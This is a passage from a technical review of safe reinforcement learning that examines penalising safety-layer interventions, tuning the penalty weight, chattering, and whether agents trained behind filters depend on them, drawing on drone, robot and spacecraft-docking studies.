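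In the energy task, TD3 failed to find a policy that rarely triggers the layer and still performs well, although one exists. A2C with a weight of 2 needed only 2.2 interventions per episode and scored −13.4, better than TD3 at any weight. A battery saves the most money when it charges fully on cheap power, which takes it to the edge of its permitted range. An agent that avoids the edge loses some of that saving, but the A2C result suggests that this does not explain TD3's loss. The A2C energy figures need some caution because, in theory, a penalty critic should give A2C exactly the same results as a reward penalty, and it does in the other three tasks but not in this one.

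On the pendulum, the more likely problem is that the penalty is too large relative to the reward. The agent's control input ranges from −8 to +8. Under the published formula with a weight of 2, a correction of 4 subtracts 32 points, while TD3 without a penalty loses only 11.5 points in a whole episode. Penalties this large early in training could dominate the values the critic has to learn and obscure small differences in task reward.

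The per-sample loss partly tests this idea, because it penalises the policy directly without changing the critic's targets. With that loss, returns on the pendulum stayed between −8.1 and −8.8 for TD3 and between −7.1 and −8.0 for A2C across all four weights. The layer's position also differed for TD3, but that made little difference without a penalty. The harm on the pendulum therefore seems to come from adding a large penalty to the reward, not from discouraging interventions. In the seeker task, the per-sample loss also lowered A2C's return, to −40.7 at a weight of 2, which fits a real conflict between safety and the task.

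*CSPO* (2026), which covers penalties for breaking constraints, warns that large penalty coefficients can make gradient estimates noisier and agents too conservative. *Viability of Future Actions* warns that a very high failure penalty may cause numerical instability when a neural network estimates the values.

The penalty helped most clearly when the unpenalised agent triggered the layer on most steps and performed poorly. This pattern comes from only eight cases, but a separate experiment fits it. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC to balance a pole on a moving cart behind a projection layer. Without a penalty, 4 of 10 runs never learned and ended with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the layer mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates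 were almost identical across the whole range.

A squared penalty with a weight of 0.3 raised all four stalled runs to between 134 and 137 and did not affect the healthy runs. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly. As with A2C on the pendulum, the penalty fixed a severe learning failure and worked less well when it was larger.

Avoiding interventions can also help an agent do its task, because interventions waste time. Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025), in *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, trained a simulated robot to map unknown areas. They tried four reward designs, each with and without a fixed reward of −1 on steps where the safety layer intervened, and tested the agents on 100 random maps. The penalised agents generally triggered the layer less, and the agent that explored fastest was a penalised one,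 which had covered more than 99% of the map after 1,000 steps. The −1 also replaced any reward for newly seen areas on that step, so an intervention could reduce the robot's reward by much more than one point. They tried only one size of penalty, so their results don't show how much the size affects the robot.

### When a larger penalty brings more interventions

In the seeker task, A2C's interventions rose from 57 without a penalty to 100 at a weight of 1. The latter figure was the same in every test episode, so the layer was probably correcting every step. Over the same range, the return fell from −19.5 to −50.2. TD3 moved in the same direction at weights of 1 and 2.

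Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance and to the fact that A2C already performed well without a penalty. They don't explain why interventions increased, so any explanation of the increase is an inference.

One possibility is that the agent reduced the size of its corrections at the expense of their number. A squared penalty charges very little for small corrections. Suppose the unpenalised agent needs 57 corrections of size 1 on its way round the obstacles, while another agent stops in front of an obstacle and keeps pushing gently towards the goal, which takes 100 corrections of size 0.1. At a weight of 1, their scores would be:

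- moving round the obstacles: −19.5 − 57 × 1² = −76.5
- pushing against the obstacle: −50.2 − 100 × 0.1² = −51.2

The second agent has the better penalised score even though it triggers the layer more often and earns about 31 points less from the task. The correction sizes here are invented, and the published tables give only counts.

Alternatively, the penalty may have disrupted training, and the agent never learned a good route. The average correction size would help to distinguish the two explanations. Small corrections would suggest that the agent was exploiting the squared penalty, and large ones that it had failed to learn.

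The task doesn't require so many interventions. TD3 averaged 42 interventions and a return of −26.3 with the layer in the policy and a per-sample loss of weight 0.1. That was fewer interventions and a higher return than TD3 achieved with the layer in the environment and no penalty.

### Penalising false alarms

Without a penalty, a cautious verifier that rejects a safe action reduces the agent's reward only by changing the action. A penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid any place where these false alarms are common, even if the corrections themselves do little harm.

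In the passage example, suppose only 1 of the 4 expected interventions prevents a collision and the other 3 are false alarms. A layer without false alarms would intervene once, so the passage would remain the best choice up to a penalty of 0.6 instead of 0.15. At a penalty of 0.2, a robot with this layer crosses the passage and earns a task reward of 1, while a robot whose layer raises false alarms takes the detour and earns 0.4. With no penalty, both robots would cross and earn 1.

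Penalties based on correction size are usually smaller for a false alarm near the edge of the verified set, but the shape of the set can reverse this. Markgraf and colleagues note that designers commonly approximate the true safe set with a convex set that fits inside it. Suppose a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and can choose a sideways acceleration between −1 and +1. Values between −0.3 and +0.3 lead to a collision, and the rest are safe. A convex set can't include both safe ranges without the dangerous one between them, so the layer verifies only the left range, from −1 to −0.3.

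| Proposed acceleration | Would it hit the obstacle? | Executed acceleration | Squared penalty, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| +0.8 | No | −0.3 | 1.21 |

The penalty is about 13 times as large for the safe proposal as for the dangerous one. A larger weight would push the agent harder to the left, even if the goal were on the right.

A cautious safety layer can reduce return even without a penalty. Kushwaha and Biron tested layers that limited the speed of two simulated running robots. After training, they tried a fixed series of safety margins, from widest to narrowest, until one failed a statistical test of how often it allowed a violation, and kept the last one that had passed. The margins they kept were between one and four times as wide as the originals. With them, the two-legged Walker's return fell from 2,546 to 318 and the HalfCheetah's fell from 2,710 to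 1,878, largely because the robots moved more slowly. Some of the drop came from preventing real violations, since the original margin had let the Walker break its speed limit in about 80% of episodes. But a penalty would have given a robot training behind the wider margin another reason to slow down.

False alarms may also become less common during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a layer that learns the environment's behaviour while the agent trains. At first, the cautious version usually treats every action as unsafe. Its first update, after 1,000 episodes, changes it so much that the agent's reward drops for a while.

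Before that update, the agent would learn little about its actions from a constant penalty, because it would receive the penalty whatever it proposed. An off-policy algorithm would also keep learning from these early penalties after the update unless the designer recalculated them. Leaving the penalty out until the layer has enough data to distinguish between actions would be safer.

In simulation, a designer can estimate how common false alarms are. After each intervention, the simulator copies the state, executes the rejected proposal in the copy and then hands control to the failsafe controller. If the controller keeps the copy safe, the rejection was a false alarm. This gives a minimum count, because another controller might have kept some of the other copies safe. If the count is high, making the verifier less cautious is likely to help more than adjusting the penalty weight. *A Survey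 of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that a poorly designed shield can make an agent too conservative because it never experiences some parts of the environment. A smaller penalty doesn't let the agent reach those parts.

### A procedure for tuning the weight

These results support starting without a penalty and adding one only if there is a problem to fix. A practical procedure has six steps.

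1. Train several runs without a penalty. If the return is good and the layer rarely intervenes, stop there.
2. Put the corrections on a common scale. Kushwaha and Biron divide each component by half the width of its permitted range, so the largest possible correction to any component is 2, whatever its units.
3. Use the recorded corrections to calculate what the agent would have paid per episode at different weights. The lowest weight in the sweep should make this total small compared with the task return, and the highest should make the two similar.
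4. Train at weights spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3.
5. Discard the weights that clearly lower the task return. If interventions are costly in themselves, pick the remaining weight with the fewest. Otherwise pick the one with the highest return, and the smaller weight if two are close.
6. Train again at the chosen weight with new random seeds, and report those results.

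Changing the penalty by a factor of about three at a time is less likely to skip the useful range than changing it by a factor of ten. Tenfold steps may have skipped that range in the navigation task in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The size of the penalty needs to be checked on each new task. Kushwaha and Biron multiplied the penalty for violations by 0.1, 1 and 10 in agents that trained without a safety layer. The cart-and-pole agents avoided all violations only when the penalty was multiplied by 10, which cut returns on the quadrotor tasks by 44% to 61%. For their intervention penalty, they chose a weight of 0.3 on the cart and pole and used it for every other task. With this weight, the agents never broke a limit that the layer enforced in any of the six balancing and tracking tasks, but without a sweep on each task we can't tell whether another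 weight would have produced higher returns.

The designer should record task return, intervention rate and correction size separately, because the penalised return combines all three. An agent can raise its penalised return by doing the task better, triggering the safety layer less often or needing smaller corrections. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends reporting both the share of episodes over the safety-cost budget and the size of the excess, because the two measures ranked the methods differently in two of its five environments.

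The table lists the patterns to look for as the weight increases.

| Task return | Interventions | Likely diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nearly unchanged | Too weak | TD3, quadrotor, weight 0.1 |
| Higher or unchanged | Much lower | Useful | TD3, quadrotor, weight 0.5 |
| Lower | Close to zero | Too strong | TD3, energy, weight 1 |
| Lower | Unchanged or higher | Misdirected | A2C, seeker, weight 1 |
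| Good in some runs, very poor in others | Varies widely between runs | Unstable | Probably A2C, pendulum, weight 1 |

The designer can lower the weight if the penalty is too strong, but if it penalises the wrong things, changing the weight only makes the problem larger or smaller. The designer should then check where the interventions happen, whether they are false alarms, and whether many small corrections have replaced a few large ones. A linear or constant penalty would penalise the small corrections more heavily.

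The right intervention rate depends on the task. With the same weight of 0.3, the layer in Kushwaha and Biron's experiments intervened on less than 2% of steps for the cart and pole, about 26% for the Walker and about 86% for the HalfCheetah. The last two are running robots that earn reward for speed, which the layer limits, so good policies stay near the limit. Calzolari and colleagues also saw interventions rise with the number of obstacles and fall on larger maps. A designer should therefore compare weights on the same set of test environments.

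Repeated runs matter even more when choosing a penalty weight than in other tuning, because a bad weight may ruin only some of them. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained several A2C runs at each setting and compared their interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. It then resampled the runs many times and picked the best setting each time. The same method can show how stable the choice of penalty weight is. If 0.3 is best in 55% of the resamples and 0.1 is best in 45%, the data don't show clearly which weight is better.

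The interquartile mean can hide a failed run, because it leaves out the lowest quarter of runs and would therefore exclude a single failure among seven. An ordinary mean can also obscure a failure. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's comparisons, four runs had returns near 136 and one stalled at 31, giving an average of 115. Reporting the worst run alongside the average avoids both problems.

The last step needs new seeds because the best result in a sweep is partly luck. If four weights were equally good and each measured mean had a standard error of 4, the highest of the four would overstate the true return by about 4 points on average. That is large compared with the 6.6 points that TD3 gained on the quadrotor. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this bias by using separate seeds for tuning and evaluation.

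Some methods for constrained reinforcement learning adjust the weight on safety costs during training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this approach as common and stress that the results depend strongly on the weight. A designer could do the same for interventions by raising the penalty weight whenever the safety layer intervenes more often than a target rate.

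The designer then has to choose the target instead of the weight. In the passage example, noise alone causes interventions on 20% of steps. If the target were 5% and the noise did not fall, the weight would keep rising until the robot took the detour.

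## Training when the safety layer stays on

If the same safety layer will run after training, the agent never has to be safe on its own. The designer can judge the agent by its task return with the layer on, and an intervention matters only if it causes a problem, such as jerky movement.

### Chattering

*Chattering* occurs when an agent keeps pushing against a limit and the safety layer keeps correcting it, so the executed commands swing back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe it as a common result of designing a controller without considering the safety layer.

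The drone from the earlier examples can chatter at its gauge. Suppose it reaches 8.5 metres at 1 metre per second, and its policy always proposes full acceleration towards the wall.

| Second | State at the start | Proposed | Executed | State at the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 m, +1 m/s | +2 | −2 | 8.5 m, −1 m/s | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 m, −1 m/s | +2 | +2 | 8.5 m, +1 m/s | 1 |

The third second repeats the first. The drone swings between 8.25 and 8.75 metres, but it ends every second exactly at the gauge and earns as much as a drone that hovers there. Training with the layer on therefore gives the agent no reason to stop swinging. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't rule out such swinging, because it concerns return, not smoothness. An intervention penalty does favour hovering. A squared penalty with a weight of 0.1 subtracts 1.6 points every other second for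 a correction of size 4.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering from the executed commands. They divide each change between successive commands by the length of a time step, square the results, add them up and take the square root. Over a 60-second episode, the chattering drone makes 59 changes of size 4 and scores about 31, while a hovering drone scores 0. The measure also counts changes that the task requires, so a drone flying a curved path can't score 0, and a sluggish one may get a low score.

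### A simulated quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested training with a filter in simulation, using a small quadrotor called the Crazyflie 2.0. A PPO agent set the thrust of its four rotors 50 times a second and had 5 seconds to fly a figure of eight. At each step the agent received a reward of exp(−2 × distance²), where distance is measured from the drone to its reference point, so perfect tracking would have scored 250 in total. But the position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would have broken them.

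The safety layer was a predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead and corrected each action as little as possible. The researchers made three changes to ordinary training:

- They filtered the agent's actions during training as well as in the tests.
- They subtracted a squared intervention penalty from the reward.
- They started episodes only from states in which the filter could find a safe route.

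The comparison agents trained without any of these changes, and most instead lost a fixed amount of reward for every step in violation. The researchers trained agents five times in each setting and tested them from 100 starting states. The return and chattering columns below show results with the filter on, and the last column shows the return with it off.

| Training | Return | Chattering | Training steps in violation | Time per training step | Return, filter off |
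|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 16.4 ± 17.0 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 10.0 ± 13.8 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms | 229.0 ± 10.1 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 4.7 ± 2.9 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms | 206.8 ± 14.6 |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 9.4 ± 2.9 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
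| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 3.8 ± 3.0 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

The best agent with all three changes had about 7% more return and less than half the chattering score of the agent from ordinary training with no penalty. It beat the best agent with a violation penalty by only 3.8 points, which is small compared with the spread, and it chattered more than that agent. At a weight of 10, the three changes gave almost the same return as a violation penalty of 0.1, with slightly smoother commands. A well-chosen violation penalty therefore did nearly as well once the filter was on.

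The difference during training was much larger. Agents from ordinary training broke a limit on at least two thirds of their steps, compared with about one step in 450 for the filtered agents. The filtered agents still broke some limits because the filter could relax them when it found no feasible plan. None of the agents broke a limit in the final tests with the filter on.

### The sevenfold speed-up

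Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that their fastest agent reached 80% of its final performance seven times faster than the fastest agent from ordinary training. Their agent had all three changes and a penalty weight of 10, while the ordinary agent had no filter and a violation penalty of 0.01. Because the three changes were tested together, this comparison doesn't show how much the intervention penalty contributed.

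Each agent's target was 80% of its own final return. The two targets were about 169 and 167 points, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The filtered agent's lead shrank later in training. The other agent needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200.

These ratios count training steps, but going by the times in the table, each step took five times as long with the filter (13.5 milliseconds against 2.7). Training in a seventh of the steps would therefore save only about 30% of the computing time, and reaching a return of 200 would take almost three times as long as without the filter. The number of steps matters more when an agent trains on a physical machine. A real drone that takes 50 commands a second spends 20 milliseconds on each step with or without the filter, provided the filter finishes its calculation in that time.

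### What the penalty adds to filtering

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained agents with every combination of the three changes, using a penalty weight of 1. Filtering nearly eliminated violations during training, especially together with safe starting states, which also made learning much faster. The penalty raised the return, smoothed the commands and reduced violations during training. Combining all three gave the highest return, though two other combinations produced smoother commands. In this comparison, the researchers credit filtering and safe starting states with helping agents reach 80% of final performance ten times faster, without mentioning the penalty.

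The plots show these combinations without exact figures for the penalty's share. The last four rows of the table give some numbers for the penalty's effect, because they differ only in penalty weight. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 cut the chattering score from 9.4 to 3.8 and lowered the return by only 1.9 points. Raising it further to 100 smoothed the commands only slightly and lowered the return by another 8.3 points. Violations during training stayed at about 0.2% throughout, so the filter was preventing them and a larger penalty did not reduce them further.

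The clearest measured benefit of a larger penalty on this task is therefore smoother control. Raising a violation penalty from 0 to 1 had a similar effect in ordinary training, cutting the chattering score from 16.4 to 3.2. During testing, the filter planned its corrections over two steps instead of one, which reduced chattering for every agent and may have narrowed the differences between them.

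### Switching the filter off

Removing the filter cut the return from more than 210 to 11 at a weight of 0.1 and to 31 at a weight of 1. At 10 and 100, the average return hardly changed, although the spread at 10 rose from 14 to 50. The weight that gave the best return with the filter on therefore produced an agent that could barely fly the path without it.

Every agent broke limits once the filter was off, even those trained with the heaviest penalties, though larger penalty weights led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even after training with a penalty. If it does, the agent's dependence on it does not reduce its return, but a filter failure in flight could be much more serious at a penalty weight of 1 than at 10.

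### Flights on a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie with agents trained only in simulation. They trained these agents in a more detailed simulator that included the drone's own control software, and added noise and random variation to prepare them for real conditions. The agents set the drone's roll and pitch 25 times a second and had to fly a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum return of 375. They tested each setting in five flights with the filter on.

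| Training | Return in flight | Chattering in flight | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 ± 15.9 | 47.7% | 14.4 ms |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 ± 5.0 | 14.3% | 14.2 ms |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 ± 13.0 | 11.9% | 16.4 ms |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 ± 6.0 | 6.3% | 16.4 ms |
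| All three changes, weight 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 ± 8.7 | 2.7% | 16.1 ms |

At a weight of 1, the agent earned 20% more than the agent from ordinary training with no penalty. It earned only 4.4 points, or 1.4%, more than the agent with a violation penalty, and its commands were 39% less smooth by the chattering measure.

The paper reports 7% more chattering than with the violation-penalised agent, but this figure matches the agent with a weight of 10, which earned 2% less return. The small gain in return and the small increase in chattering therefore come from different agents. The headline comparison with ordinary training also combines two agents' results. The 20% gain in return comes from the agent with a weight of 1, and the 35% drop in chattering comes from the agent with a weight of 10.

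Across the three filtered settings, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 cut chattering by about a third and the return by about 3%, much as in the first simulation. This time, violations during training also fell as the weight rose. The filter couldn't prevent every violation because its model was less accurate here and the simulator added noise. An agent that kept away from the limits may have avoided some of the violations that the filter didn't prevent. The violation rates varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points at a weight of 0.1.

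### How much filtering achieves without a penalty

Two other studies measured training behind a filter without any intervention penalty. Oh and colleagues trained SAC to drive a simulated car in two tasks, one with a goal among pillars and one that rewarded fast circling inside a square wall. They compared filtered training with ordinary SAC, where each violation ended the episode. Over five runs, the filtered agents matched or exceeded the final return of ordinary SAC. One version of the filter simulated each proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and it prevented every violation. Agents trained with that version also learned much faster in the circling task, where an agent seeking reward is likely to hit the wall. The gain was smaller in the goal task because the shortest route was often safe.

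Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of letting the policy train through the filter. In a similar circling task, their full method achieved a return of 19.2 and never broke a limit. When the policy did not learn from the filtered results, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of episodes were unsafe, even though the filter ran during the test. This supports their argument that a policy can adapt to a filter without a penalty.

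A study of a drifting car provides further evidence about filtering, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty either. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to guide a simulated car through a long, controlled skid. The planner chose how sharply the car should turn and estimated the road's grip. A separate controller set the steering and drive force. A filter predicted the car's motion ten steps ahead and adjusted the chosen turn to keep the car within 1.5 metres of its path.

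With the filter, the mean heading error was 42% lower and the mean distance from the path was 26% lower than with the same planner alone, but the error in the car's speed rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.48 metres per second. Training took about 15% longer, at 19 hours 15 minutes instead of 16 hours 43 minutes.

The reward subtracted points for tracking errors, with a further deduction for errors beyond 1.5 metres, and gave −100 when the controller could find no solution. None of these terms depended on how much the filter changed the planner's output. The filter's corrections still shrank during training, so a decline in corrections is not by itself evidence that a penalty has worked. The filtered planner also still used the filter during the test, so its lower errors reflect both what it learned and the filter's direct help.

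### Controlled tests of adding a penalty

To isolate the penalty's effect, a study has to keep the filter on and change only the reward. The quadrotor benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues and the weight comparison by Markgraf and colleagues did this in simulation, and in both, the effect depended heavily on the algorithm. Two newer studies tested a reward with two added safety terms.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained two agents to move a simulated point robot to a goal among obstacles. Both had a control barrier filter, but the second also lost points for proposing actions that broke the filter's safety condition and for needing correction, with the correction penalty levelling off for large corrections. With the filter on, the first agent succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 random test environments and the second in 99.0%. This difference of two environments is well within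 chance, and there was little room for improvement. The penalties made a large difference only when the researchers removed the filter.

The same kind of reward severely hurt performance on a harder task. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used it in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* to train teams of simulated robots that had to cross an arena at the same time. With three robots and four obstacles, the agents reached almost none of their goals, even with the filter on. A simple goal-seeking controller combined with the same filter reached about 95% of the goals, so they were attainable.

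Gadipudi and colleagues blame the term based on the safety condition, because it penalises moving towards any limit, and every route through a crowded crossing involves moving towards one. Their comparison changed both terms together, so it leaves unclear how the robots would have performed with the correction penalty alone. It still shows that a safety term that is harmless in open space can stop agents from doing a crowded task at all.

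There is less evidence from hardware. Yang and colleagues had a humanoid robot climb stairs up to 30 centimetres high without a filter, and compared it with a robot trained with neither the filter nor the added reward terms. Zhang and colleagues kept the filter on when they pushed a humanoid standing near boxes that represented a person. It regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one, but they reported no safety statistics for the physical robot. Of these hardware tests, only the Crazyflie flights varied the penalty weight with the filter on, but they did not include a filtered agent with a weight of zero.

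## Training when the safety layer will be removed

Some designers train an agent behind a safety layer and then run it without the layer, which may need a detailed simulator or more computing power than the finished machine has. Yang and colleagues leave the filter off their humanoid robot partly because noisy position estimates make a filter hard to run on real hardware. Without the layer, the agent's proposed actions are carried out unchanged, including those the layer would have corrected, and these can cause accidents.

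### Testing for dependence

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) calls an agent dependent on its safety layer if it needs the layer to behave safely and successfully. The study tests for dependence by running the same trained agent with the layer on and with it off, without further learning. The agent is dependent if its return and success rate fall sharply with the layer off, but not if they stay about the same.

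The test has to include episodes without the safety layer because an agent's dependence on the layer can be hidden while it is on. At 7 metres, for example, projection changes the drone's proposals of −1, +1 and +2 to −1, so three agents that make these proposals all reach the gauge. With the layer off, only the agent that proposes −1 reaches it, and the other two hit the wall.

An agent that never triggers the layer behaves the same way with or without it. An episode can therefore turn out differently only if the layer would have intervened at least once, which gives an upper limit on the danger of removing it:

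probability of a violation, layer off ≤ probability of a violation, layer on + probability of at least one intervention

Wagener and colleagues prove a version of this inequality. Both terms on its right-hand side can be measured while the layer is still on. If a sound layer intervenes in 3% of episodes, at most 3% of episodes would contain a violation without it. The figure may be much lower, since some interventions are false alarms.

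The inequality uses the share of episodes with an intervention, which can be far higher than the share of steps with one. If the drone triggers its safety layer on 1% of steps, independently at each step, about 45% of its 60-second flights contain an intervention.

### Docking a spacecraft with the layer off

Hamilton and colleagues used PPO and SAC to train 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, safety layer and training method. They tested each trained agent in 100 episodes with the layer on and 100 with it off. One task was to balance a pendulum. In the other two, a spacecraft had to dock with another, in two dimensions in one task and three in the other. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit fell as it approached, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24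 at 20 metres.

The docking tasks had four kinds of layer, which combined two ways of checking an action with two ways of correcting it. An *explicit* layer uses a safe region that the designer works out in advance, while an *implicit* layer simulates a backup controller to check whether it could keep the spacecraft safe. A *simplex* layer, the failsafe form of replacement, hands control to the backup controller. An *active set-invariance filter* is a form of projection. The pendulum had only an implicit simplex layer.

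Some agents trained without a safety layer, with or without a penalty for violations. The rest trained with a safety layer and either received no penalty, received a constant penalty for interventions, or had the executed actions stored in place of the proposed ones. Storing executed actions worked badly with PPO, as it had in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues.

On the pendulum, PPO earned about 988 points out of 1,000 with or without the intervention penalty, whether the safety layer was on or off, because the trained agents never triggered the layer. PPO's docking results varied much more. In each cell below, the first figure is for agents trained behind the layer without the penalty, and the second is for agents trained behind the layer with the penalty.

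| Task and layer | Success, layer on | Success, layer off | Steps in violation per episode, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 0.85, 0.88 | 0.83, 0.89 | 155, 1 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 0.92, 0.73 | 0.34, 0.46 | 148, 148 |
| 2D, explicit projection | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.23, 0.80 | 127, 153 |
| 2D, implicit projection | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.19, 0.77 | 115, 156 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 0.60, 0.94 | 0.55, 0.93 | 134, 1 |
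| 3D, implicit simplex | 0.50, 0.89 | 0.44, 0.92 | 152, 1 |
| 3D, explicit projection | 0.68, 0.89 | 0.54, 0.89 | 133, 6 |
| 3D, implicit projection | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 | 90, 78 |

In the two-dimensional task with the implicit simplex layer, the agents clearly depended on the layer. Without a penalty, they docked in 92% of episodes with the layer on and 34% with it off. The penalty raised the success rate with the layer off to 46% but lowered the rate with it on to 73%. This narrowed the gap by 31 percentage points, mostly because the agents did worse with the layer on.

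Even the rise from 34% to 46% could be due to chance. Hamilton and colleagues report four sets of two-dimensional agents that trained without a layer or a penalty, one set for each layer comparison. With the layer off, their success ranged from 20% to 47%, even though no layer had affected their training.

In three-dimensional docking with the same kind of layer, the penalty raised success with the layer off from 44% to 92%, a gain too large to attribute to chance. But agents trained without the penalty succeeded in only 50% of attempts with the layer on, so removing it lowered their success by just 6 percentage points. The penalty made agents better at docking both with and without the layer, which is a different benefit from ending their dependence on it.

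Even agents that dock successfully with the safety layer off can fly unsafely. For agents trained with the two projection layers in two dimensions, the penalty raised success with the layer off from about 20% to nearly 80%, but the spacecraft still broke the speed limit on about 150 steps per episode. Agents trained with the explicit simplex layer and no penalty docked almost as often with the layer off as with it on, but broke the speed limit on two thirds of their steps. A test of whether agents depend on the safety layer should therefore count violations as well as successes.

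### The size of the docking penalty

The penalty in the docking tasks was only 0.001 per intervention. In two dimensions, agents trained with the implicit simplex layer but no penalty triggered the layer about 137 times per episode. At that rate, the penalty would have subtracted 0.14 points from a return of about 2. Hamilton and colleagues penalised agents without a layer at least 0.1 per step for speeding, which is at least 100 times as much.

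Hamilton and colleagues say that an agent can't incur the speeding penalty while a safety layer is on, because the layer prevents all violations. Their results suggest that some of the layers let violations through. In the three-dimensional task, agents trained with the implicit simplex layer and no intervention penalty scored −33 when tested with the layer on. Test returns include both the speeding and intervention penalties, but the layer's 153 interventions account for only 0.15 of that loss. Speeding is the only item in the published reward that could account for the rest.

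The results for the explicit simplex layer in three dimensions also suggest this. The penalised agents never triggered the layer in 1,000 test episodes, yet they broke the speed limit about once per episode with it off. Since an agent that never triggers a layer behaves the same without it, the layer must have failed to prevent these violations.

If the penalised agents also lost points for speeding during training, that larger penalty may explain much of their improvement. The full results fit this explanation. In four of the 16 combinations of algorithm, docking task and layer, the returns with the layer on show no sign of speeding. In these four, the intervention penalty never clearly reduced violations after the layer was removed. It reduced them in nine of the other twelve, and by 85% or more in seven of those nine.

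The study is therefore weaker evidence for intervention penalties than its success rates suggest. A very small penalty did little to reduce dependence on the safety layer, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that PPO is more prone than SAC to becoming dependent on the safety layer. But SAC docked in at most 11% of episodes under any training method, so its success rate could hardly fall when the layer was removed. They note that the reward was designed for PPO. SAC agents trained with the layer but no penalty also broke the speed limit on hundreds of steps per episode when run without the layer, which does not suggest independence.

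### Learning from real violations

Hamilton and colleagues found that the most reliable method was to train without a safety layer and penalise violations. Agents trained this way with PPO docked in 68% to 93% of episodes in two dimensions and 79% to 89% in three. They broke the speed limit on only about one step per episode.

Agents trained behind a layer with an intervention penalty docked as often or more often in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two they did far worse, and in several they broke the speed limit much more. Training without a layer had no such failures, probably because the agent trains under the conditions in which it will later run. It learns that speeding is penalised, and because this penalty grows with the excess speed, it can also learn that going slightly too fast is better than going much too fast. It also spends time above the speed limit, so it gets practice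 at slowing down.

This method is unusable where training itself has to be safe, because the agent must commit violations to learn from them. A real spacecraft might not survive a violation. In a simulator, violations do no damage, so a designer who trains only in simulation and will run the agent without a safety layer may not need one at all.

Where training has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend an intervention penalty with an explicit simplex layer. Only this layer produced penalised PPO agents that, in both docking tasks, docked in about 90% of episodes and rarely broke the speed limit. They suggest that simplex layers work well because they intervene only at the last moment, which leaves the agent freer to explore. Projection starts correcting the agent earlier, as the agent nears the limit.

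### Penalising blocked moves

A much larger penalty was also not enough in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022). The agent played a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors to collect apples without crashing. At each crossing, the safety layer calculated the lowest collision probability the agent could achieve over about the next 15 steps if it entered each corridor. It then blocked any corridor whose probability was above a threshold, which is a form of masking. If every corridor was above the threshold, it left the safest one open.

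In one version of the training, the agent lost 100 points for every corridor the safety layer blocked, the same number as for losing the game. This penalty applied to all blocked corridors at a crossing, whether or not the agent would have chosen them. It therefore gave the agent more information than an ordinary intervention penalty, which applies only to the action the agent proposes.

Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps. The table gives the results for an agent whose reward encouraged it to cut off the other snake, a risky way to win. Wins are out of 1,000 games.

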